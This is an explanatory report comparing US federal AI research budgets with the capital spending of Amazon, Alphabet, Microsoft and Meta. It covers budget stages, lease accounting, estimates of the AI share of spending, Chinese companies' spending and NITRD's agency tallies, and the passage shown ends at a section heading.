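# Government AI research budgets compared with private capital spending on frontier AI

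## What is being compared, and why it matters

Companies, not governments, pay for most of the computing behind advanced artificial intelligence. Their largest cost is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The four largest hyperscalers, the companies that run computing at very large scale, are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Together they spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, according to a Financial Times count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). The US government's open spending on AI research in fiscal year 2025 was about $4.2 billion, close to a hundredth of that amount. This estimate comes from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the yearly report to Congress from the federal programme that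 coordinates computing research.

The gap has probably widened since. At the end of October 2026, the four companies expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the calendar year, according to the tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The White House requested $2.8 billion from Congress for AI research in fiscal 2026, a third less than the estimate for fiscal 2025.

Both sides of the ratio are less certain than they look. *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026) gives Bloomberg's figure of $359 billion for the same four companies' 2025 capex. The two counts differ by $51 billion, about twelve times the federal research figure. The two sides also measure different things. Company capex includes equipment that has little to do with AI, while the federal figure covers research and leaves out most of what agencies spend on buying and running AI systems.

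People often make the comparison to argue about whether a state could build frontier AI without the commercial labs that now train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The gap between $4 billion in government AI research and $400 billion in company spending does not show that a government couldn't match the companies, because federal AI research is small partly by design. NITRD describes it as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". The same government spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares that sum with the 2026 capex plans of the four hyperscalers and SpaceX, which total as much as $828 billion. But the defence total doesn't show that the government could match the companies either, since much of it is already needed for pay, ships and maintenance.

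The answer also affects what inspectors would have to monitor under an international agreement on AI. If only a few companies can afford frontier training, inspectors could concentrate on those companies, most of which publish accounts. If a defence ministry could pay for such training from a secret budget, inspectors would also have to track government purchases of chips and electricity. The comparison is also relevant to rivalry between states. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), a US policy group, contrasted the market dominance of firms such as OpenAI and Google with China's rising public research spending and its subsidies for computing power.

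### How a government counts

A US budget figure can come from any of several stages, and newspapers seldom specify which. The president first sends Congress a request, and Congress then passes laws that grant more, less or none of it, which produces the enacted budget. The two can differ widely. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the National Science Foundation, a leading civilian funder of AI research, 124% more than the president had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Quoting the request as the budget would understate the agency's funding by more than half. Figures for total AI research in fiscal 2025 also differ. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-analysis service, cited a plan of $3.3 billion, while NITRD later estimated $4.2 billion.

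Congress usually funds a programme through two acts. The authorization act sets up the programme and its terms, and often states a sum that Congress may later provide. The appropriation act then provides the money. If the regular appropriations are late, a continuing resolution funds agencies, typically at the previous year's level. A supplemental appropriation can add money during the year.

An appropriation grants budget authority, which is permission to commit money for a given purpose. The agency uses that permission when it incurs an obligation, which the Congressional Budget Office defines as "a legally binding commitment", such as a signed contract. The outlay occurs when the agency pays. Years can pass between the appropriation and the outlay, and some authority expires unused. The Pentagon has two years to obligate its research and development money, so its "actual" figure for one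 year can include money that Congress granted the year before.

A second distinction is between discretionary and mandatory funding. Congress provides discretionary funding through yearly appropriation acts and mandatory funding through other laws. Most mandatory funding pays for programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, which run on eligibility rules and need no new vote each year. Almost all defence spending used to be discretionary, but the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 includes $350 billion of mandatory money alongside $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI is among the priorities for the mandatory part.

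The $350 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). Congress has used it mainly to bring existing tax and mandatory-spending laws into line with its own budget plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*. Reconciliation complicates any count of AI money in two ways. First, Congress can pass one part of the request without the other, so a single "defence budget" of $1.45 trillion adds together sums with different chances of becoming law. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request in summer 2026, Congress had passed neither the authorization act nor the defence appropriation act for the year. Second, reconciliation money is harder to trace.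 The 2025 law funded broad purposes as well as particular weapons, and came without the usual document that ties each provision to a budget line.

The defence budget also divides money into titles according to its use. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) pays for developing technology, procurement for buying finished equipment, and operation and maintenance for running it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $343.7 billion of RDT&E and $413.1 billion of procurement. An AI system can draw on all three titles over its life, but a count of AI research covers only the first. The White House budget office's R&D totals also leave out some late-stage development that the Pentagon funds from RDT&E.

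### How a company counts

A company that buys a server records the purchase as capex and deducts the cost from profit gradually over the server's expected life, which accountants call depreciation. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft puts the life of servers and network equipment at two to six years and that of buildings at five to 15. Electricity, salaries and most rent are operating expenses, which reduce profit in the year the company incurs them.

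The cost of training AI models can appear in both capital expenditure and R&D expense. Microsoft includes AI training costs in R&D expense, along with depreciation of the equipment its researchers use. Adding Microsoft's capital expenditure to its R&D expense therefore counts some chips twice, once when Microsoft buys them and again as they depreciate.

Leases complicate the comparison further. A finance lease resembles a purchase on credit, and the company includes it in capex even though it has paid little or no cash yet. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and is excluded from capex. In the spring quarter of 2026, Microsoft reported capex of $41 billion but paid only $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. Finance leases of $5.6 billion account for roughly the whole difference.

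Whether a lease counts as a finance lease or an operating lease depends partly on the building's estimated useful life. A lease that covers most of that life is generally a finance lease. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, so a 15-year lease now covers 60% of the building's life instead of all of it, and more such contracts become operating leases. As a result, Microsoft's 2026 capex forecast fell from roughly $190 billion to roughly $175 billion, though its investment plans had not changed. Microsoft had a further $329.1 billion of leases, mostly for data centres, that had not yet begun in June 2026. BTW Media noted that this sum is neither current debt nor current capex.

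### One data centre, two sets of books

An invented example shows how these rules apply to a single purchase. A data centre costs $10 billion, of which $4 billion is for the building, including power and cooling, and $6 billion is for the servers. The buyer signs the building contract in January 2027 and pays half in June and half in November. It orders the servers in March 2028, receives and pays for them in November, and opens the centre in January 2029.

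Suppose first that the buyer is a company whose accounts follow the calendar year. It records capex of $4 billion in 2027 and $6 billion in 2028. This spending doesn't reduce its profit until the centre opens. From 2029 it deducts from profit $1 billion a year for six years for the servers, and $160 million a year for 25 years for the building.

If the buyer is instead a ministry under US federal rules, Congress grants the full $10 billion for fiscal 2027 and gives the ministry two years to commit it. The ministry records obligations when it signs contracts and outlays when it makes payments. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year it ends in, so each November payment counts toward the next year's outlays.

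| $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Each year, 2030–2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company: capex (calendar year) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company: depreciation (calendar year) | 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Ministry: budget authority (fiscal year) | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministry: obligations (fiscal year) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministry: outlays (fiscal year) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

For 2027, the ministry reports $10 billion in budget authority but only $2 billion in outlays, while the company reports $4 billion, even though both bought the same centre on the same days. Their figures also differ in later years. The federal budget records most spending when the cash is paid, so after 2029 the ministry shows only the cost of power, repairs and staff, while the company keeps recording depreciation on the building until 2053.

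Whether the ministry's $10 billion counts as research depends on how it uses the centre. The White House budget office counts research facilities, including their land and sewer lines, and major research equipment as R&D. The whole sum can therefore enter the federal R&D total if the ministry uses the centre for experiments, but none of it does if the ministry uses the centre to sort intelligence reports.

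If the company took the building on an operating lease, its capex would fall to the $6 billion for servers, though it would control as much computing as before. A ministry could also rent computing time from the company instead of buying machines, paying each year from its operating budget. The cost of the same machines would then appear in the company's capex and, gradually, in the ministry's budget, so a total of public and private spending would count it twice.

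### The order of work

Which figures are useful depends on the question. For how much AI science a government supports, the relevant figures are research grants and companies' R&D expense. For whether a state could train a frontier model, they are what a lab pays for computing and how much computing the state could obtain, and research grants are barely relevant.

Private spending is the better place to start because listed companies publish audited accounts, though counting it still requires decisions about leases and about how much capital expenditure is for AI. Unclassified government spending comes next, measured at the same stage of the budget throughout and including procurement and operating money as well as research. Classified spending needs separate treatment because outsiders cannot count it. The United States publishes the totals of its intelligence budget but not what the money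 buys, so outsiders can establish at most a ceiling and a plausible range below it. Chinese and European figures follow other budget rules and need their own sources.

The comparison works only if the figures on both sides cover payments and include the same kinds of cost. The reporting periods also differ. Federal fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026, and the hyperscalers' capex forecasts cover calendar 2026. All three periods overlap only from January to June 2026.

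The question of whether a government could redirect enough money comes last because the answer depends on both how much is needed and how much could be redirected. An analyst who starts with that question can easily compare a $1.45 trillion defence request, which Congress may never grant in full, with a capital spending total that omits hundreds of billions of dollars in leases.

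## Counting what companies spend

The four largest hyperscalers report capex every quarter, and Fitzgerald has added up the yearly figures for a decade. The table below uses those totals, which follow calendar years and include finance leases. The 2025 column comes from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on Fitzgerald's site, Platformonomics. The company figures for 2023 are calculated from Fitzgerald's 2024 amounts and growth rates.

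| $ billion, calendar years | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (October forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53.4 | 83.9 | 134.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32.2 | 52.5 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28.0 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 41.3 | 75.6 | 118.0 | 170 |
| Total | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

Growth in combined capex has sped up each year, from 62% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, and the October forecasts imply 73% to 78% in 2026. By the end of September 2026, the four companies had spent over $515 billion that year. To meet their forecasts, they need to spend another $205 to $225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as the $210 billion they spent in the previous quarter.

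Amazon's forecast of $220 billion looks low. Its share of the nine-month total is about $179 billion, which leaves only $41 billion for the fourth quarter, after $78.7 billion in the third. Part of the mismatch may arise because Amazon forecasts cash payments, while Fitzgerald also counts its finance leases. But finance leases made up just 1% of Amazon's capex in 2024. Unless the company has started leasing much more, it will probably end the year above $220 billion.

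Early forecasts have been too low before. *Tracking Tech's Tectonic Transformation*, a note by Griffiths, Chalfin and colleagues from the credit research firm CreditSights, reports that the four companies planned to spend roughly $350 billion in 2025. The companies spent $416 billion.

The companies have mostly not given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft plans to spend over $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and says the amount will rise in early 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027. The asset manager PIMCO reported a lower consensus among analysts, $870 billion for the five largest hyperscalers, but the same consensus put 2026 spending at nearly $690 billion, which four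 companies alone now expect to exceed.

Cash may come to limit how much the four companies can spend. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs and capex) fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the summer quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. If capex grows this fast again in 2027, the companies will have to borrow much more, sell shares or draw down their reserves.

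### How the 2026 forecast moved

A figure for "2026 capex" depends heavily on the month it was looked up, because the companies update their forecasts when they report quarterly results. Fitzgerald lists the versions side by side.

| $ billion | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
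| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

At the start of the year, Angelo (2026) put the total at more than $630 billion in Fortune. The October total is about $90 to $110 billion higher, but the companies didn't order that much more computing in the meantime. Much of the increase came from Microsoft, which had given no calendar-year forecast in January. The earlier total therefore relied on an outside estimate of $140 billion for Microsoft, and the company's own figure in April was $50 billion higher.

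In July Amazon added $20 billion and attributed the increase to memory prices, so the increase paid for no additional machines. Alphabet added $15 billion, mainly because capacity was arriving faster than it had expected. Microsoft's $15 billion cut came only from a change in its lease accounting. With that $15 billion added back, the July total is $735 to $760 billion and the October total is $735 to $755 billion.

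Microsoft made a further cut of $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity that it rents from them, as Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reported. In the same month, Meta (2026) raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion.

Prices also affect comparisons over longer periods. Fitzgerald noted that by April executives were complaining less about a shortage of capacity than about the soaring cost of components. The rise in capex from 2025 to 2026 therefore overstates the growth in computing power. A government entering the market now would face the same prices.

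### Which year, which companies, which leases

"Microsoft's 2026 capex" can mean spending in either the fiscal or the calendar year. In fiscal 2026 the company reported quarters of $34.9 billion, $37.5 billion, $31.9 billion and $41 billion, or about $145 billion in all. Its forecast for calendar 2026, which starts six months later, is $25 billion higher, at $170 billion, because spending is growing so fast. Analysts mix the two kinds of year. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026*, for example, listed a projection for Microsoft's fiscal year alongside Meta's plans for the calendar year.

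Totals published as "hyperscaler capex" also differ in which companies they include. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) put the 2026 total for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft at $495 billion. A month earlier, Chalfin and Pugh's *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (2026) had projected about $750 billion for five companies, the usual four and Oracle. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, counts six companies and expects more than $785 billion.

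A company's capex for a given year depends on the definition used, and companies define it differently. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses the companies' regulatory filings for this reason. Suppose a company signs a finance lease for servers worth $10 billion and repays $1 billion of that in the first year. Microsoft would add $10 billion to that year's capex because it counts the full value of new finance leases. Meta would add $1 billion because it counts only the principal repaid on them. Alphabet would add nothing because it counts only cash paid for property and equipment.

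Microsoft also includes in its capex equipment it has received but not yet paid for. In the summer quarter of 2025, its capex exceeded its cash payments by $15.5 billion, of which new finance leases made up only $11.1 billion. Unpaid bills presumably account for most of the rest.

For every company, Epoch AI adds cash payments for property and equipment to the value of new finance leases. By this measure, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent nearly $500 billion in 2025, and their capital spending had grown by 72% a year since the spring of 2023. Chalfin and Pugh's projection implies about $450 billion for the same five companies in 2025, so differences in method and definitions can change the total by tens of billions of dollars.

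Finance leases matter most for Microsoft, where they came to $29 billion in 2025, about a quarter of its capex. If Bloomberg left them out of its 2025 count, the omission would explain more than half of the $51 billion gap between its figure and the Financial Times's. Cash payments alone are the closest match to a government's outlays, but they leave out machines a company is already using.

These totals exclude leases that have not started. Six large US companies had about $1.2 trillion of data-centre lease commitments, including more than $820 billion for leases that had not started, according to Moody's figures in Caixin Global (2026). EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* (2026) reported that Meta's future data-centre leases grew from $183 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter. Alphabet had a further $924 billion of purchase commitments at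 the end of September.

The companies will pay for these commitments over many years, and part of what Alphabet has promised to buy will become capex when the equipment arrives. Adding the commitments to capex forecasts for later years therefore counts some of the money twice. It is better to list them separately, to show how much future spending the companies have already promised.

Companies rent some data centres whose construction costs don't count as the tenant's capex. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and it will start renting the facilities in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald reported that when Meta set up the Louisiana venture in 2025, its finance chief said construction costs would no longer count as capex and Meta would record its 20% stake as another type of investment. The rent will be an operating expense.

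### How much of it is for AI

The companies do not disclose what share of their capex goes to AI. The 75% estimate comes from Chalfin and Pugh (2025). In November 2025, their *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* forecast that the five largest hyperscalers would spend about $602 billion in 2026, with about $450 billion going to AI infrastructure and the rest to traditional cloud computing and other business lines.

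Chalfin and Pugh gave the 75% figure in the public summary of a client report, and the summary doesn't explain how they reached it. IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, then published the same numbers in a blog post, *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026*, without mentioning CreditSights. Two sources that give 75% may therefore both rely on one firm's judgement.

The AI share has also changed over time. For 2025, CreditSights estimated that about $200 billion of the four companies' planned $350 billion, or 57%, was for AI. The 2026 estimate uses an outdated total, since Chalfin and Pugh raised their projection from $602 billion to about $750 billion three months later. If non-AI spending stayed at $150 billion, the AI share would now be 80%.

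Amazon's accounts help set an upper limit on AI's share of the four companies' capex, because Amazon reports the capex of its cloud division, AWS, separately. AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of Amazon's $134.7 billion in 2025. Most of the other $38 billion went to the retail business, including its warehouses and trucks, and to a satellite network. So even if every data centre the four companies built that year had been for AI, the AI share could not have been much above 91%. Platformonomics says the most common error in counts of Amazon's spending is attributing all of its capex to AWS.

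Another rough check is to compare current capex with the $155 billion the four companies spent in total in 2023, before the boom. If their non-AI spending has stayed at that level, AI accounts for 63% of capex in 2025 and about 79% in 2026. These shares could be too low, because some of the 2023 money was already for AI, or too high, because ordinary cloud services have grown since and their servers need the same expensive memory.

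For Microsoft, Epoch AI suggests using growth in the total stock of property and equipment. This measure largely excludes spending to replace old machines, but it still doesn't separate AI servers from other servers.

An AI share of about 75% is therefore plausible for 2026 but too high for earlier years. Applying it to the highest October forecast, $740 billion, gives $555 billion. An error of five percentage points in the share would change that figure by $37 billion.

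AI infrastructure is also used for much more than training frontier models. Alphabet's data centres serve Search, YouTube and cloud customers, and Meta uses AI to improve its recommendations and advertising. S&P Global expects inference, the running of trained models for users, to be the main use of AI computing by the end of the decade. A state training a frontier model for its own agencies would not need to duplicate most of this infrastructure, but it would have to keep buying equipment. About 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the summer of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years.

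### What the frontier labs spend

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Meta, which released its first frontier model in 2026, trains its models in-house. The capex table already includes the machines these labs use, but Alphabet doesn't say how much of its capex is for developing models.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from the hyperscalers, so for them it is mostly an operating expense, on top of salaries. The computing bill combines experiments, the training of finished models and the cost of serving customers. An analyst comparing this spending with a state programme would want the cost of serving customers listed separately, because a government with thousands of users would need far less capacity for it than a company with hundreds of millions.

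Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, NDTV Profit reported. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, up from about 7% in the year to June. At that rate the payments would come to $40 billion a year, roughly Meta's capital spending in 2024. The $10 billion includes a share of revenue that OpenAI passes to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft less than that for computing. But OpenAI also gets computing from other suppliers, so its total computing bill may have been more than $10 billion.

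Anthropic has committed to using 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips to train its Claude models, and it has made similar pledges to Google and Microsoft, according to S&P Global. Converting a number of chips into yearly spending requires the rental price and the dates the chips come into use. Neither the Microsoft payments nor the chip pledges include what the labs spend on staff.

### Counting the same machines twice

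Adding the labs' computing bills to the hyperscalers' capex to get an industry total would double-count spending, because the labs largely rent machines whose purchase is already in that capex. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

An invented example shows the size of the error. A cloud company buys servers for $12 billion at the start of 2026 and rents all of them to a lab for six years at $4 billion a year. The cloud company spends $0.8 billion a year on power, repairs and staff.

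| $ billion | 2026 | Each year, 2027–2031 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company: capex | 12.0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Lab: computing bill | 4.0 | 4.0 | 24.0 |
| Capex plus computing bill | 16.0 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| Cost of buying and running the servers | 12.8 | 0.8 | 16.8 |

Adding capex to the lab's bill counts the servers twice. The total comes to $36 billion over six years, but the lab's $24 billion in rent already covers the $12 billion cost of the servers, along with $4.8 billion of running costs and $7.2 billion of profit for the cloud company. A state that rented the same machines on the same terms would pay $24 billion. If it could buy and run them as cheaply as the cloud company does, it would pay $16.8 billion.

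An estimate of how much companies invest in computing should count capex and exclude what labs pay to rent computing. The cost of running a lab includes its computing bill and salaries, but not the hyperscalers' capex. A combined total can add the labs' salaries and any machines they own to the hyperscalers' capex, since neither is in the hyperscalers' accounts.

Longer rental chains make double counting worse. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda, and from Oracle. If it uses those machines to serve OpenAI, the same chips appear as capex for their owner, as a rental cost for Microsoft and as a computing bill for OpenAI.

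A capex total can count the same machines twice. Microsoft lowered its capex forecast when rented capacity was late, which suggests that it treats some rental contracts as finance leases and includes them in capex. If the owner also recorded the machines as capex when it bought them, a total that includes both companies counts them twice. A total for only Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft largely avoids this problem, but adding Oracle or CoreWeave introduces it.

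### Chinese companies

Moody's expects capital spending by China's leading technology companies to rise from $65 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* (2026). Moody's expects the six US companies in its comparison to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, between five and six times the Chinese total, and close to $1 trillion in 2027.

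Estimates for 2025 differ more. The four US hyperscalers spent $416 billion, 6.4 times Moody's figure for Chinese companies. BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank, reports in *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) that the research firm Rhodium Group put US companies' data-centre investment at about ten times that of Chinese firms. Rhodium compares data-centre investment, while Moody's covers companies' whole capex, and the two may also include different firms.

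Three large Chinese companies publish quarterly figures for capital spending. In the quarter to June 2026, Alibaba reported 67.7 billion yuan, or about $10 billion. Tencent's spending rose 176% from a year earlier to 52.8 billion yuan, and Baidu's nearly tripled to 11.4 billion yuan. Together they spent just under $20 billion, about half of what Microsoft reported for the same quarter.

Older announcements are a poor guide to the current pace of spending. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, an average of about 32 billion yuan a quarter. It invested 126 billion yuan in the fiscal year to March 2026, almost exactly a third of the total. In the following three months it spent more than twice the promised quarterly average.

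The largest Chinese figure is also the least certain. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, was discussing capex of up to $70 billion for 2026. That would be more than double its 2025 spending, and the company intended to pay for much of it from its roughly $50 billion of 2025 profit.

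Moody's seems to count most of ByteDance's planned $70 billion. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu kept up their June-quarter pace for a whole year, they would spend about $78 billion, and adding ByteDance's $70 billion would bring the sum to $148 billion, close to Moody's $140 billion. If ByteDance only repeats its 2025 spending, which was below $35 billion, the Chinese total would be nearer $105 billion, and the six US companies would be spending more than seven times as much.

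Chinese companies also get more building for their money. Moody's notes that data-centre buildings and cooling cost much less per megawatt in China, and that regional governments help with land, subsidies and tax breaks, separately from any data centres the state plans. According to the International Energy Agency, the United States had 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and China had 28, a much smaller gap than the one in capital spending.

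But those gigawatts include ordinary data centres from before the AI boom, and they don't measure how advanced the chips inside are. US export rules keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, and Moody's judges that Chinese alternatives still lag behind them. China's shortfall in computing power for frontier training is therefore probably larger than its shortfall in data-centre capacity, and more money alone wouldn't close it while China can't buy the best chips.

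## Counting open US government spending on AI

The US government publishes no single total for its AI spending, so analysts estimate it in different ways. Some add up the research that agencies tag as AI, which came to $4.2 billion in fiscal 2025. Others search federal contracts for the term "artificial intelligence", which gives $7.2 billion of commitments over two and a half years. Others count the AI and autonomy items in the defence budget, which total about $112 billion in the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027. This last figure is the least reliable, because Congress may never grant most of it and nearly half is for a drone programme.

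### Research that agencies tag as AI

NITRD has reported federal spending on AI research every year since the budget request for fiscal 2020, after an executive order called for a standard way of counting it. Agencies sort their computing research into 12 subject areas, including AI. They report a project under AI, as core AI, when AI is its main purpose. When a project mainly concerns something else, such as robots or medical data, the agency reports it under that subject and estimates how much of the money supports AI. NITRD calls the estimated amount the AI crosscut.

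A project's classification depends on small differences in purpose. Research on security flaws unique to AI systems counts as core AI. General cybersecurity research has its own subject area, and the crosscut includes only the AI part. Work on a brain-inspired chip counts as core AI if the design is optimised for neural networks, and as general computing research otherwise.

For fiscal 2025, NITRD estimates $2.36 billion for core AI and $1.83 billion for crosscut AI. The AI column in the main budget table includes only the core figure, so it omits 44% of the total.

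The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, accounts for more than half of the crosscut, so its decisions about what to count as AI affect the total more than any other agency's. NIH seems to apply fixed percentages instead of reviewing its projects each year. It counts 40.3% of its data-management research and 24.3% of its computing infrastructure as AI in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026.

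The percentages can change between editions. In the previous edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), AI made up 30.5% of NIH's data-management research in every year. Both editions cover fiscal 2024. The figure for NIH's data-management research that year rose only from $1,311 million in the previous edition to $1,328 million in the newer one, but the AI part rose from $400 million to $535 million, nearly all because of the higher percentage.

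DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, reports its budget separately from the rest of the department. It reports all the money it labels as AI under core AI and none as crosscut, which leaves some AI work out of the count. In the 2024 edition, DARPA attributed a $21 million fall in its data-management research to the end of four AI programmes, including Machine Common Sense. It had counted part of those programmes as core AI but tagged none of the data-management money as AI. DARPA also spent an estimated $731 million on electronics research in fiscal 2025 and tagged none of it as AI.

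The Pentagon and DARPA together account for $855 million, or 20%, of the fiscal 2025 total, although NITRD's website describes the series as "nondefense". Some intelligence research seems to be missing. The National Security Agency and IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, take part in NITRD but have no lines in the budget tables.

The supplement also counts little of the government's own computing as AI. Agencies put an estimated $1.9 billion into high-capability computing infrastructure and its applications in fiscal 2025 and tagged $230 million of it, or 12%, as AI. The Energy Department, which runs the largest public supercomputers, tagged $60 million out of $772 million. The narrow tagging is reasonable in a count of AI science, but an analyst estimating how much computing the government could turn over to AI training should start from the larger figures.

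### Totals by agency

The table adds core AI and crosscut for each agency. The figures for fiscal 2023 and for the 2025 request come from the 2024 edition, and the others from the 2026 edition. The enacted columns show budget authority and include supplemental money. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| $ million | FY2023 enacted | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 enacted (estimate) | FY2025 requested | FY2026 requested |
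|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,072 | 1,270 | 1,265 | 1,117 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation | 798 | 825 | 890 | 691 | 517 |
| Energy Department | 216 | 468 | 646 | 360 | 531 |
| Pentagon, except DARPA | 326 | 483 | 531 | 362 | 394 |
| DARPA | 335 | 322 | 324 | 314 | 242 |
| Other agencies | 461 | 543 | 536 | 473 | 391 |
| Total | 3,207 | 3,911 | 4,191 | 3,316 | 2,823 |

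The $3.3 billion that Federal Budget IQ cited for fiscal 2025 matches the president's request rather than the amount Congress enacted. The Pentagon's 2025 figure includes a $100 million supplement for AI. Without that supplement, defence AI research outside DARPA would have fallen from $483 million to $431 million.

The growth since fiscal 2023 may not be real. In the 2024 edition, spending on AI research fell from $3.2 billion in fiscal 2023 to $3.0 billion in fiscal 2024. The 2026 edition puts fiscal 2024 at $3.9 billion, which would mean growth of 22%. NIH, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Energy Department each raised their fiscal 2024 figures by more than $200 million between the two editions. NITRD notes that agencies tend to spend more on high-priority research than they request, because they receive and fund more proposals. That may explain part of the revision, but NIH's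 new percentages suggest that agencies also relabelled existing work.

Joining the editions may also cause a smaller error. The 2024 edition lists a $47.5 million AI supplement for the Food and Drug Administration in fiscal 2023, and the 2026 edition lists one of the same size in fiscal 2024. If both entries refer to the same money, the table counts it twice under "other agencies".

### What civilian agencies will get in 2026 and 2027

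For fiscal 2026, the latest supplement gives only the president's request of $2.8 billion, although Congress had finished most of that year's science funding in January 2026, four months before NITRD published the supplement. Congress largely preserved the research money that the White House wanted to cut, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Actual spending on AI research in fiscal 2026 is therefore probably well above $2.8 billion.

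NSF alone could account for a large part of the difference. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026. About 10% of its budget went to AI in fiscal 2025, and the same share in 2026 would be about $860 million, compared with the $517 million in the request.

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that July, compares the enacted budgets with the requests for fiscal 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models.

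| $ million | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, all activities | 8,750 | 3,963 |
| NSF, AI | no separate figure | 655 |
| NIST, all activities | 1,847 | 854 |
| NIST, AI | 56 | 73 |
| CAISI (part of NIST's AI money) | about 11 | 27 |

Under the request, both agencies would lose more than half of their budgets, but AI would do better than their other work. AI would make up about 17% of NSF's budget, though the agency would still spend less on it than in fiscal 2025. The $655 million comes from NSF's own list of priority areas, which may not follow NITRD's definitions, so it may not be comparable with the figures in the earlier table. NSF would fund 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%.

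Authorized sums are an even worse guide to NSF's budget. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $18.9 billion for the agency in fiscal 2027, nearly five times the request and more than twice what Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026.

The Energy Department has also received AI money outside the yearly appropriations. The reconciliation law of July 2025 gave it $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems, and gave its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, $115 million to use AI to speed up its national security work. NITRD marks the agencies whose figures include supplemental money, and the Energy Department is not among them, so the department's $646 million for fiscal 2025 probably leaves out this $265 million.

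In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to build a platform for AI-driven science, a project called the Genesis Mission. The project is meant to connect national supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and federal data, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. By the end of the year the department had signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and foundations. The platform uses supercomputers the department already runs, so part of its cost will probably be reported as computing spending, little of which agencies label as AI.

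Some federal AI money goes to testing models that companies have built. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the nuclear security agency requested an extra $30 million for fiscal 2025 to start building computing capacity for attack-and-defence tests on open-source and commercial AI systems. CAISI does similar work, and its whole requested budget is $27 million. Microsoft spends more than that on capex in two hours at its 2026 rate.

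### Contracts that mention AI

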